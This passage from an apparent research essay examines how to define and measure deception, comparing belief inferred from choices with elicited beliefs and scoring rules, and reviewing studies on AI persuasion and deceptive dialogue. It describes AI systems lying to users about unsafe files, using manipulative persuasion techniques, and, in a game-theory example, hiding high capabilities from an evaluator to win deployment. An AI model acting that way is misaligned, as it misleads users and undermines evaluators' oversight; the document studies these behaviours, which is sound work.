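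A player who chose at random would fail about two thirds of the time, so the stated beliefs had some connection with play. But careless slips don't explain all the failures. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allowed for random error in both tasks, and they still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind both. Participants seemed to think harder about their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions.

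This is awkward for anyone who infers belief from choice, because the belief that best explains a player's action may differ from the one the player reports. Such a difference doesn't show that the reported belief is the true one, since the player may have had no definite expectation until asked. Asking can even change how people play. Rutstrom and Wilcox found this effect in a repeated game in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were very uneven.

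### Investors who believe and wait

People's decisions might match their stated beliefs more closely when they manage their own savings than in laboratory games, which are unfamiliar and have small stakes. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a large panel of wealthy individual investors about the returns they expected, and matched the answers to records of what each investor owned, when they traded and how often they logged in.

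Giglio and colleagues report that investors who expected higher returns held only slightly more of their portfolios in equities, about 0.7 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of expected return. The response varied with how wealthy, attentive and confident the investors were and how often they traded.

Timing matters even more for the decision-based test. Giglio and colleagues found that changes in investors' beliefs did not predict when they would trade, but did affect the direction and size of the trades they made. So if a chatbot gave one of these investors a false account of a company's prospects, the investor might believe it for months before trading. A modeller who treated every day without a trade as a decision to hold would mistake inattention for a belief about the company.

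### Deceiving someone by telling the truth

A speaker who expects to be distrusted can deceive by telling the truth. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, studied this with a game the economist Uri Gneezy used in 2005. A sender knows how much money options A and B would pay each player, while the receiver knows nothing about the payoffs. The sender tells the receiver that one option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses. Option A is always better for the receiver and B for the sender, so "A will earn you more" is true and "B will earn you more" is a lie. The receiver never finds out what the other option would have paid.

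Gneezy measured deception by how often senders lied. Sutter also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. Many who told the truth expected the receiver to disbelieve them and pick the other option.

| Payoffs in euros (sender, receiver) | Lied, expecting B | Told the truth, expecting B | All senders expecting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5, 6. B: 6, 5 | 41% | 25% | 67% |
| A: 5, 15. B: 6, 5 | 33% | 28% | 61% |
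| A: 5, 15. B: 15, 5 | 56% | 32% | 89% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

A sender who tells the truth but expects the receiver to choose B might not intend to deceive. Some people tell the truth on principle, even when they expect the receiver to doubt or ignore the message. To learn the senders' motives, Sutter ran the game again with small teams and filmed the senders' discussions. Of the 52 teams that sent the true message, 37 expected the receivers to choose B. In their discussions, 34 of those 37 teams argued that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would not believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying.

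Unlike a definition based on lying, Ward and colleagues' definition covers this kind of deception, because it doesn't require the sender's message to be false. A receiver who disbelieves a true message and picks B acts as though B pays more, and would have picked A if they had known the truth. The test therefore attributes a false belief to the receiver. The sender doesn't share that belief and intended the receiver to pick B, so all three conditions hold.

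Most of these attempts probably failed, however, because 72% of the individual receivers followed the message. A sender who told the truth hoping to be doubted usually sent the receiver to the better option.

That 72% does not measure how many receivers believed the message. Sutter asked only the senders about their expectations. A receiver with no other information loses nothing by following the message, so thinking it slightly more likely to be true than false is reason enough to follow it. The receivers also had no equivalent of scanning the file. They had to pick A or B, so the test attributes an outright belief to every receiver, including any who had no opinion. In another experiment that Sutter describes, about a third of receivers ignored the message and chose the same option whichever message they received. A receiver who always picks A believes, according to the test, that A pays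 more, even if the choice was arbitrary.

### Distrusting an AI and following it anyway

Research on AI advice usually separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them.

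In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both what people chose and how confident they were. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each of these, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

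| The AI's first four answers | Students who adopted its fifth answer | Average shift in confidence towards that answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 48 points |
| Half right | 80% | 30 points |
| All wrong | 61% | 19 points |

The students in the last row had just watched the AI get four questions wrong. They recognised that it was often incorrect and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Surprisingly, 61% still switched to its answer, whereas about 40% would have done so by chance given how unsure they had been.

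Their confidence in the AI's answer went up too, although the rise was only marginally significant, so they may have believed what they acted on, even though at first sight they seemed not to. People seem able to distrust a speaker in general and still find a particular argument convincing. A modeller therefore can't find out whether a user believes that a file is safe by asking whether the user trusts the AI.

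Belief and choice moved together in this experiment partly because a wrong answer had no penalty. The students' initial confidence implies a credence of about 0.4 in the answer the AI later defended. Adding the average shifts gives roughly 0.88, 0.7 and 0.59 for the three groups. These are all above 0.5, which is enough for someone to switch answers, but too low for the user in the file example to open the file, even with no scan available. These are averages, and some students must have ended up much surer than others. So the same conversation could lead to an attributed belief in a quiz but not in a decision about malware.

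In the fifth conversation, the AI argued for a false answer about half the time, and whether the answer was false made no significant difference to its success. When the AI had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of students. Feedback also mattered a great deal. Across the experiments in which nobody told participants the correct answers, an AI that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time.

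### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Answering a quiz question is a rather weak form of action. Two large studies from 2026 asked participants to give up money or sign a petition, as well as to state their views.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to the AI, which tried to push them towards one side, while others read cards with arguments for one side. Everyone gave their opinion again. The researchers then invited them to take a step such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and to spend part of their bonus. The table compares the cards with an AI instructed to use manipulative techniques.

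| Topic | Changed sides (AI, cards) | Took a further step (AI, cards) | Committed money (AI, cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 65%, 35% | 20%, 17% (not significant) | 62%, 52% |
| Policy | 49%, 31% | 40%, 34% | 15%, 12% (not significant) |
| Supplements | 55%, 46% | 21%, 20% (not significant) | 11%, 10% (not significant) |

For supplements, the AI changed people's preferences without any clear effect on what they did. This doesn't show that people believed the AI but didn't act on it, because the researchers offered each person a trial of whichever supplement that person had ended up preferring. Someone the AI converted from one supplement to the other might have bought the second instead of the first, which would leave the number of buyers unchanged. A better measure here would be how many people bought the supplement that the AI recommended. The percentages also describe different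 groups, because only people who initially disagreed with the AI or the cards could change sides.

The comparison between countries is stronger evidence that the same change in stated belief doesn't lead to the same amount of action everywhere. On policy and supplements, participants in India were more likely than those in the other countries to take a step or commit money, but less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held.

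*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

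The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. Helping them plan when and how to sign worked better.

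These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, and with only 15 and eight data points they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. But Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at who responded, and found that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition and increased signing mainly among people who already had. Much of its effect was therefore to get supporters to act on views they already held.

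That matters for a modeller who observes only the signatures. Suppose a supporter signs after the conversation but would not have signed without it. A modeller who inferred the supporter's opinion from this change in behaviour would conclude that the AI had changed the supporter's mind, when it may only have led them to act on an opinion they already held.

The attitude effects may not carry over to ordinary use either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with an AI shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks with an AI that covertly tried to persuade people would have changed the vote by an estimated one percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since nobody voted, the researchers calculated this figure from how strongly people said they supported the proposal.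 The studies of petitions and portfolios are a reason for caution about predicting actions this way.

### What the law asks about the victim

Courts and regulators have to deal with people who ignored a false statement too, and they have settled on different rules.

In common-law countries, someone who sues for the tort of deceit must show that they relied on the false statement and suffered a loss as a result. The user who scanned the file would have no claim. Reliance is close to decision-based belief, but it requires that the statement influenced what the person did, which Ward and colleagues' test for belief does not. A user who would have opened the file anyway passes the test without having relied on anything the AI said.

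The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, can find a claim deceptive without identifying a victim if the claim is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably and concerns something that would matter to their choices. A company whose assistant regularly described unsafe files as safe could face FTC action even if every customer scanned the files.

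Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower. It bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if these techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The rule would be hard to apply to the lie that raised the user's credence from 0.5 to 0.9, since the user scanned the file either way.

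None of these rules requires measuring a person's credence, and they suit different purposes. Compensation requires a loss, so it makes sense to ask what the victim did. A regulator that wants to stop a practice before it hurts people should not wait for someone to act.

### Calling it an attempt

A modeller can similarly leave out the user's belief and judge only the speaker. The AI lied about the file to get the user to open it, and would have had no reason to lie if the user would certainly have opened it anyway. On that basis, the AI tried to deceive the user, whether the user then scanned the file, deleted it or ignored it.

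Sutter's broader definition of deception explicitly concerns the intention to deceive, not success. It counts every sender who expects the receiver to pick B, whatever the receiver does. Akbulut and colleagues likewise measure how often an AI uses manipulative techniques separately from whether they work. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one such technique in 30.3% of its messages about policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when only given a goal. It was about equally successful at changing people's minds on policy in both cases, so looking only at outcomes would have missed this difference in behavior.

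This may be enough for a developer who wants to train an AI not to deceive, because training changes what the AI does and doesn't affect how careful its users are. But the label "attempt" applies both to the estate agent's lie about the floor, which the carpenter saw through, and to the lie that left the user 90% sure that a dangerous file is safe. The second lie partly worked, and a report on what happened to users should mention this.

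The speaker's aim can also be hard to establish. Sutter could ask the senders what they expected and listen to their discussions. The modeller has to infer an AI's aim from its behaviour, using the intention test. Suppose the AI knows that this user scans everything. Then it can't be trying to get the user to open the file, and a test that looks only at this decision would detect no aim. But the AI might still be lying so that the user will vouch for the file to a colleague.

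### Asking about other decisions

The modeller can instead keep the requirement of a false belief and ask what the user would have done if faced with a different choice. Suppose the modeller again removes the scan, keeps the reward of 10 for opening a safe file, and sets the loss from opening an unsafe one to L. The user should then open the file if c is above L/(10 + L).

| Loss from opening an unsafe file (L) | Credence needed to open | Before the lie (0.5) | After the lie (0.9) |
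|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Either | Open |
| 40 | 0.8 | Delete | Open |
| 90 | 0.9 | Delete | Either |
| 100 | 0.91 | Delete | Delete |

The lie changes the decision whenever the loss is between 10 and 90. It seemed to have no effect only because the actual loss was 100. The same method also gives an answer for the employee who has to delete attachments and the person who was merely curious, since the modeller can imagine that both are free to open the file.

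The attributed belief depends on the stakes, however, as it did in the war game, so the modeller should choose the decision before looking at the results and give a reason for the choice. If "believes" means "thinks more likely than not", a natural choice is a decision where the loss from being wrong equals the gain from being right. If the concern is harm, a better choice is a decision the user is likely to face next, such as whether to forward the file.

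The rest of the definition has to change too. Its first condition is about the decision the user actually made, and the AI can't have caused a choice that never took place. The modeller would instead have to ask whether the AI meant to make the user willing to open the file in the chosen situation.

Rerunning a software target's decision with different payoffs only takes more computation. Sahbane and colleagues already rerun their target's decision with added information, and they could change the payoffs in the same way. The modeller can't reset a human user and offer them a different choice. The modeller could calculate what a rational person with a credence of 0.9 would do at a loss of 40, but would have to assume the credence, which the decision was supposed to reveal.

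## Asking the user, or modelling belief directly

A modeller can ask a user what they believe instead of inferring it from their decisions. If an AI has said that an unsafe file is safe, the modeller can ask the user how likely it now seems that the file is safe, and pay for an accurate answer. Alternatively, the modeller can give the user's credence its own variable in the model, with a rule for how messages change it. Either way, the belief is no longer defined by the user's decision about the file, but the modeller can still get the belief wrong.

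### Paying for an honest answer

Asking the user adds a second decision to the game. The user sees the AI's message, reports a number r between 0 and 1, and earns a payment that depends on r and on whether the file turns out to be safe. The payments must give the user an incentive to report what they actually think.

The obvious way to pay users for reporting their beliefs encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a user reports a probability r that a file is safe, and the modeller pays £r if it is safe and £(1 − r) if it isn't. A user with a credence of 0.9 would expect to earn £0.82 by reporting 0.9, but £0.90 by reporting 1. Anyone who thinks the file is more likely safe than not does best to report 1.

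Economists call a payment rule proper if honest reporting maximises a person's expected payment. The best-known example is the quadratic scoring rule. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a version that pays

100[1 − (r − x)²]

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person with credence c expects a squared error of c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r². Multiplying this out gives r² − 2cr + c, which equals (r − c)² + c(1 − c). The expected payment is therefore

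100[1 − c(1 − c) − (r − c)²]

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = c. So the person does best by reporting honestly, whatever c is.

In Liu and Saona's example, an investor asks an analyst how likely a project is to succeed. The analyst's credence is 0.75. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way.

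### From yes or no to a matter of degree

Ward and colleagues' test handles this new decision badly. A user who knew the file was safe would report 1, and one who knew it was unsafe would report 0. A report of 0.8 matches neither, so the test attributes no belief to the user, and the same is true of 0.99. The test can classify the report only when the user is certain, even though this decision reveals the most about the user's credence.

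The modeller can instead use the number the user reports, r. The file is unsafe, so the correct answer is 0 and the user's error is r. If the lie raised the report from 0.5 to 0.9, it increased the error by 0.4, even though the user then scanned the file. To find the starting figure, the modeller can ask users before and after the message, or compare users who received the message with similar users who didn't. If the modeller still needs a verdict of "deceived" or "not deceived", they have to choose a cut-off and justify it.

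The rest of the definition should still refer to the original decision, because the AI wants the user to open the file and gains nothing from what the user reports to a researcher. If the report replaced the original decision throughout, the definition would require the AI to intend to influence the report. The AI has no such intention, so no lie about the file would count as deception.

Asking the user for a credence separates belief from the decision again, because a user who reports 0.9 could consistently open the file, scan it or delete it. The report can still differ from the belief, since a typing error would change the report without changing what the user does next, just as the clerk's slip changed the recorded bet in the guessing game. A model where belief causes action must therefore treat the report as a measurement of a separate credence variable, and the accuracy of that measurement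 limits the accuracy of the model.

### Why paid answers can still be wrong

The quadratic rule is proper only for someone who cares about the average payment. Liu and Saona's analyst might well prefer a certain 75 to a gamble that could pay only 43.75, and would then report 0.5. Milder risk aversion shifts the report less. For example, a user with a credence of 0.9 whose utility is the square root of the payment would do best to report about 0.83.

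If the modeller knows how someone values money, it is easy to adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. This user values each payment at its square root, so the modeller can pay the square of the original amount. Liu and Saona work out proper scoring rules for people with exponential utility, whose choices between gambles stay the same when every outcome increases by the same amount.

Usually, though, the modeller doesn't know how risk-averse a user is. Liu and Saona also find the rules that are proper for exponential utility at every level of risk aversion. Apart from some freedom in how they score reports of complete certainty, these rules either don't depend on the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome the person called more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. Such a rule can reveal at most which outcome the person thinks more likely, which is again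 all-or-nothing belief at equal stakes.

Paying people in chances to win a prize avoids this problem. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes giving a person a fixed prize if their error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. With squared error and a random number between 0 and 1, the chance of winning the larger prize is 1 − (r − x)². Because there are only two possible payments, attitudes to risk no longer matter, and anyone who wants the larger prize should report honestly.

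Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs truthfully. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red, then asked them to report that probability. The right answer was the number the students had just read. The table shows a student's chances of winning $8 if the true probability was 0.8.

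| Report | Chance if the urn is red | Chance if the urn is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues found that 41.5% of reports were wrong when students could see how their chances of winning money depended on their report, compared with 21.7% when students were told only that honesty would give them the best chance. For probabilities other than 0.5, the gap was wider, at 52.8% against 20.3%. When students could see the numbers, their wrong answers tended to be closer to 0.5 than the true probability was. One student said they left the answer at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the money anyway. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported. The small penalty may help explain the errors, since reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers a student's chance of winning by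 only one percentage point.

If users behaved like these students, a lie that raised their credence from 0.5 to 0.9 would look weaker than it was. The problem can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition and found that men were more confident than women only when participants did not see the details of the incentives. A modeller who pays for answers should probably tell users that honesty pays best, without giving the figures.

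*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that even binarized rules assume that utility is not state-dependent. Suppose a prize would be worth three times as much to the user if the file were unsafe, because they would then need the money to repair their computer. A user whose credence that the file is safe is 0.9 would then do best to report 0.75.

### Asking without changing the answer

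Asking someone about a belief can change it. A user who had not thought about malware may start to worry when a researcher asks how likely the file is to be unsafe. Rutstrom and Wilcox found that people played differently when they were asked under a scoring rule what they expected their opponent to do, but not when they were simply asked.

Payment also gives people a reason to find out the truth. Liu and Saona want to encourage this. In their model, the agent can pay for information before reporting, and they look for the rule that makes research worthwhile at the highest possible cost. A modeller who wants to know what the AI's lie did needs to prevent such research, because a user who scans the file to win the prize will correctly report 0, and the modeller will learn nothing about the lie. The modeller therefore has to ask the question before the user can check.

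Asking users what they believe before the real decision may influence that decision, while if they are asked afterwards, they may report whatever makes their choice look sensible. One solution is to ask only a random sample of users and check whether they then behave differently from the rest.

A scoring rule also requires somebody to establish the truth, because the payment depends on it. This is easy for a file, which the modeller can scan later, but much harder when a chatbot has told a user that a pension fund will do well over the next thirty years.

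Unpaid questions avoid this requirement and may be good enough. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared two incentive schemes, one of them the binarized rule, with a flat fee for answering. The flat fee took the least time, and average accuracy was the same under all three when participants had to report probabilities they had been given. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that incentive schemes took significantly more mental effort than unpaid questions. But Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which proper incentives did better than none.

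Even an honest answer may not be the best guide to what a person will do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players often acted against their own stated beliefs. Rutstrom and Wilcox used a model of learning to estimate players' beliefs from their opponents' past moves, and these estimates predicted the players' actions better than their stated beliefs did.

### A listener that updates its beliefs

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) models the target's belief explicitly. In one of its scenarios, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to see a house. The buyer doesn't know whether the house has a garage or whether the neighbourhood is quiet, and learns about these features only from the seller.

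The buyer, or listener, starts with a prior, which is a probability for each way the house might be. When the seller says something, the listener updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new belief in s ∝ (probability of the message if s is true) × (old belief in s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and ∝ means that the listener rescales the results so they add up to 1. The listener then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the new beliefs.

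To use the rule, the listener needs assumptions about how the speaker behaves. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener, who thinks that anything the speaker says about a feature is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a user starts with a credence of 0.5 that a file is safe. When the AI says it is safe, "safe" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and "unsafe" gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The user's credence rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, as in the file example, and the user scans the file.

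This model restores distinctness because the credence has its own equation, as it does in the war game. Unlike a report, the credence can cause the decision.

Accuracy now depends on the prior and on ε. The table shows how much they change the effect of the same false message.

| Credence before the message | Chance the user thinks the AI would be wrong or lying (ε) | Credence after the message |
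|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The user in the last row distrusts the AI so much that its lie makes their beliefs more accurate. A modeller who assumed the user trusted the AI would count them as badly deceived.

Explicit beliefs don't require a trusting listener, though. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) build agents that update by Bayes' rule but also monitor whether their opponent behaves as expected. If the mismatch is too great, the agent concludes that it doesn't understand its opponent, stops acting on its beliefs about them, and switches to a defensive policy. In one test game, a sender repeatedly offers to split some money, and a receiver can accept or leave both with nothing. A suspicious receiver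 may turn down money to make exploitation costly. Such a refusal is poor evidence of what the receiver thinks of any particular offer, so it would be hard to infer the receiver's beliefs from its decisions alone.

### Measuring deception by regret

The 2025 listener model builds on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define the degree of deception as the listener's regret at having heard the speaker:

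regret = (reward from acting on the prior) − (reward after hearing the speaker)

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. (The formula in the paper subtracts the other way round, which would make helpful speakers deceptive, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

The result depends on what "reward" includes. In the file example, the user scans the unsafe file with or without the lie, for a payoff of −1 either way, so regret about the outcome is zero. If the lie had raised the user's credence that the file was safe to 0.99, they would have opened it for a payoff of −100, and the regret would be 99. If the reward also includes the accuracy of the user's beliefs, the lie causes regret even when the user scans the file, because it makes those beliefs less accurate.

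Abdulhai and colleagues call these task regret and belief regret. To test both measures, they showed 50 users short exchanges between a house seller and a buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. Users rated how deceptive each speaker was from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and each measure.

| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined |
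|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In all three scenarios, people's judgements followed the listener's beliefs more closely than the listener's losses. This supports the ordinary view that deception is about belief. The combined measure matched the judgements more closely still, which suggests that consequences matter too. But the researchers fitted the combination by regression, so some improvement was likely even if consequences don't matter. Most of the correlations are also quite low.

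Neither kind of regret depends on the speaker's intentions, so an honest mistake like the tennis umpire's can count as deception. Regret can replace the false-belief condition in Ward and colleagues' definition, but not the conditions about the speaker.

### Deceptive regret and belief misalignment

The 2025 paper uses two measures based on the listener's beliefs. Let b<sub>0</sub> be the listener's beliefs at the start, b<sub>t</sub> the beliefs after the speaker's t-th message, and φ the truth, with one number for each feature. The distance between two sets of beliefs is the sum of the differences across features, ignoring signs. For a conversation with n messages from the speaker,

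deceptive regret = (1/n) × [sum of the distances from b<sub>t−1</sub> to b<sub>t</sub>]

belief misalignment = (1/n) × [(distance from φ to b<sub>n</sub>) − (distance from φ to b<sub>0</sub>)]

Deceptive regret measures how far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction. Despite its name, it doesn't measure loss. Belief misalignment measures how much further from the truth those beliefs ended up.

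Suppose the house has a garage and the neighbourhood isn't quiet, so the truth is (1, 0). The buyer starts at (0.5, 0.5), a total distance of 1 from the truth, and the seller sends one message.

| Buyer's beliefs after the message | Deceptive regret | Final distance from the truth | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | −0.7 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | +0.7 |

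Deceptive regret is the same for the first seller, who informed the buyer, and the second, who misled them. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' own examples, a seller who tells a buyer the truth about every feature gets a deceptive regret of 2, which is high for that task, and a belief misalignment of −0.67.

Belief misalignment can still miss deception because it sums over the features. If the buyer ends with beliefs (0.9, 0.9), the seller has truthfully informed them about the garage and deceived them about the noise. The improvement on the garage cancels the error on the noise, so the score is 0. A modeller checking for deception about the noise should calculate the measure for that feature alone, which gives +0.4.

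The measure also compares only the listener's beliefs at the start and end, so a lie that the speaker later takes back doesn't affect the score. Dividing by the number of messages is also odd, because a false belief that scores 0.7 after one message scores 0.07 if the seller takes ten messages to produce it.

### Whose beliefs the study measured

Abdulhai and colleagues compared their measures with human judgement in four tasks. The tasks were the house showing, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents bargaining over books, hats and balls. Twenty annotators rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each task. The other three measures in the table come from a language model that judged each of the speaker's messages.

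| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness rating | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment came closest to the human ratings, but its lead over deceptive regret is small for a sample of 60. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.87 around 0.788.

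The more serious problem is that nobody measured a person's beliefs. Language models played both the speaker and the listener, and another language model read each conversation and guessed what the listener believed. The annotators rated how deceptive the speaker was, not what the listener believed, so their ratings support belief misalignment as a measure of how deceptive a conversation seems but don't show that the guesses about belief were correct.

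Abdulhai and colleagues prompted the model for its best guess as a single integer, and every belief in their printed examples is 0 or 1. The formulas allow for degrees of belief, but these measurements could not have recorded a rise in credence from 0.5 to 0.9.

One printed example suggests that some of the guesses were poor. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya but never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues say that this omission led the donor to believe the charity had already helped 100 children. But according to the listed beliefs, the donor thought so before the worker said anything. The positive score of 0.25 comes from two other changes. By the end, the donor supposedly believes that the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never suggested, and no longer believes that it is planning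 a kitchen.

This matters because the researchers also used belief misalignment as a training signal. They trained a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to lower its misalignment score in the house task. Its score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model. No one knows whether human buyers would have formed more accurate beliefs.

Asking people would provide better evidence. Suppose a sample of users initially give a file a 0.5 probability of being safe, and report an average of 0.7 after an AI tells them it is. If their reports are honest, an ε of 0.3 fits their beliefs better than 0.1. The modeller could then use 0.3 for similar users who weren't asked, preferably after checking it against a second sample.

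### Beliefs about the whole game

So far, the target has been unsure about one or two facts in a game it otherwise understands. A target can also be wrong about the game itself, for example about what the speaker wants. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends game models to cover these mistakes. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is much like a structural causal game. Ward also helped develop the decision-based test.

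In the main example, a human evaluates an AI whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows its capability level and reports "high" or "low". The human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is testing the AI's honesty, but the AI thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities.

| | Real game | Game the AI thinks it is in |
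|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The AI's capabilities and its report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |

The AI would do best to report honestly in the real game, but it is mistaken about the game and believes it does best to report "low" every time. So when its capabilities are high, it hides them, and the human sees this and refuses to deploy it.

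Here a belief is a probability distribution over whole games. Each possible game has its own graph, payoffs and description of what every player in it believes. The AI gives probability 1 to a game in which the human is testing for capabilities and believes that this is the game. Beliefs about beliefs can continue in this way without end. Foxabbott and colleagues add a coherence condition, which requires all players to be certain of their own beliefs.

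To predict what players do, Foxabbott and colleagues start at the deepest level of belief and work upwards. Suppose the AI thinks that the human expects an honest report. The AI then expects the human to deploy it whenever it reports "low", so it always reports "low". The human foresees this and deploys the AI only if the report is true. Foxabbott and colleagues prefer this method to Nash equilibrium, which allows the AI to expect senseless choices from the human. The human is certain about the real game, so they believe that no choice in the imaginary one can lower their payoff.

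The same approach helps clarify the dispute over the war game. Suppose the target wrongly thinks that the speaker doesn't mind being attacked and only wants to take the action that suits its type. The target then expects the speaker to defend only when strong, so seeing a defence raises its credence that the speaker is strong from 0.9 to 1. A weak speaker that knows this will defend and move the target further from the truth, which counts as misleading even on Fallis and Lewis's account. If the target understands the speaker's incentives, as in the original equilibrium, its credence stays at 0.9. The target doesn't attack in either case, so the decision-based test can't distinguish them.

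Distinctness is no longer a problem, because the modeller specifies each player's beliefs before working out what anyone does, rather than defining them by the decision. But belief still has no variable of its own, and Foxabbott and colleagues note that their framework has no single graph for the whole structure. The modeller therefore can't draw an arrow from a message to the target's belief about the game, or intervene on that belief as on an ordinary variable. To find out what the AI would do if it understood the evaluation, the modeller must give it different beliefs and solve the game again.

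The risk to accuracy is greater than in the listener model, because the modeller has to supply much more than a prior and a value of ε. The framework requires assumptions about what the target thinks the speaker wants and believes, and about where this reasoning stops. The war game shows that the target's decision won't settle these questions. Inverse planning could narrow the possibilities if the modeller assumes that the target plans sensibly. It may be simpler to ask a human user what they think the assistant would gain if they opened the file, though many users will never have thought about it.

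## Judging whether the losses matter for the purpose

Asking users what they believe, or modelling their beliefs separately, takes more work than inferring beliefs from decisions. A modeller can sometimes avoid that work by considering a decision with different stakes. But some beliefs can't be inferred from decisions, whatever payoffs and options the modeller chooses. How much this matters depends on why the modeller wants to detect deception.

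### Believers who never choose

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called weather watchers, who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Suppose someone hides the sky behind a screen painted with storm clouds, and a weather watcher comes to believe falsely that it will rain. The watcher has made no decision to compare with an informed one, so the decision-based test can't attribute any belief to it. Adding options doesn't help, because the watcher can't take them.

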